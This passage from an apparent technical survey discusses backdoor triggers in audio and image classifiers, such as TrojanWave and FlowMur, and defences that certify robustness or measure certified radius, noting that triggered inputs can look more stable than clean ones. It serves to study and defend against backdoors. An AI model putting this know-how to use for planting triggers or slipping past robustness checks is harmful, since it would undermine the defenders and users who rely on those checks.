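This follows from Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, and it lets a defender test the model without modelling rooms, loudspeakers or microphones.

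The bound applies to the best trigger in A, which may not be the one the researchers tried. TrojanWave's spectral part alone succeeded less than half as often as FlowMur's sound, although Hanif and colleagues had trained the prompt with both parts of their trigger. A defender who treated the spectral part's score as the upper limit for any sound would have badly underestimated what a sound could achieve.

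The set A also has to be large enough to include the changes that real sounds cause. TrojanWave's factors change each spectrogram entry by at most 10%, but a siren can multiply an almost silent entry by a thousand. A model that withstands every change of up to 10% could still fail on audio that contains a siren.

A guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a model's label can hold even when the label is wrong. *MDTD* uses the certified radius, the distance an input can move in any direction without changing the model's label, and approximates it for images by adding random noise. On one image dataset, the average radius was 0.005 for clean images and between 0.103 and 0.893 for triggered ones, depending on the trigger. The backdoored model was more stable when it gave the attacker's label than when it gave the correct one, so a defender who checked only stability would have rated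 the triggered images as safer.
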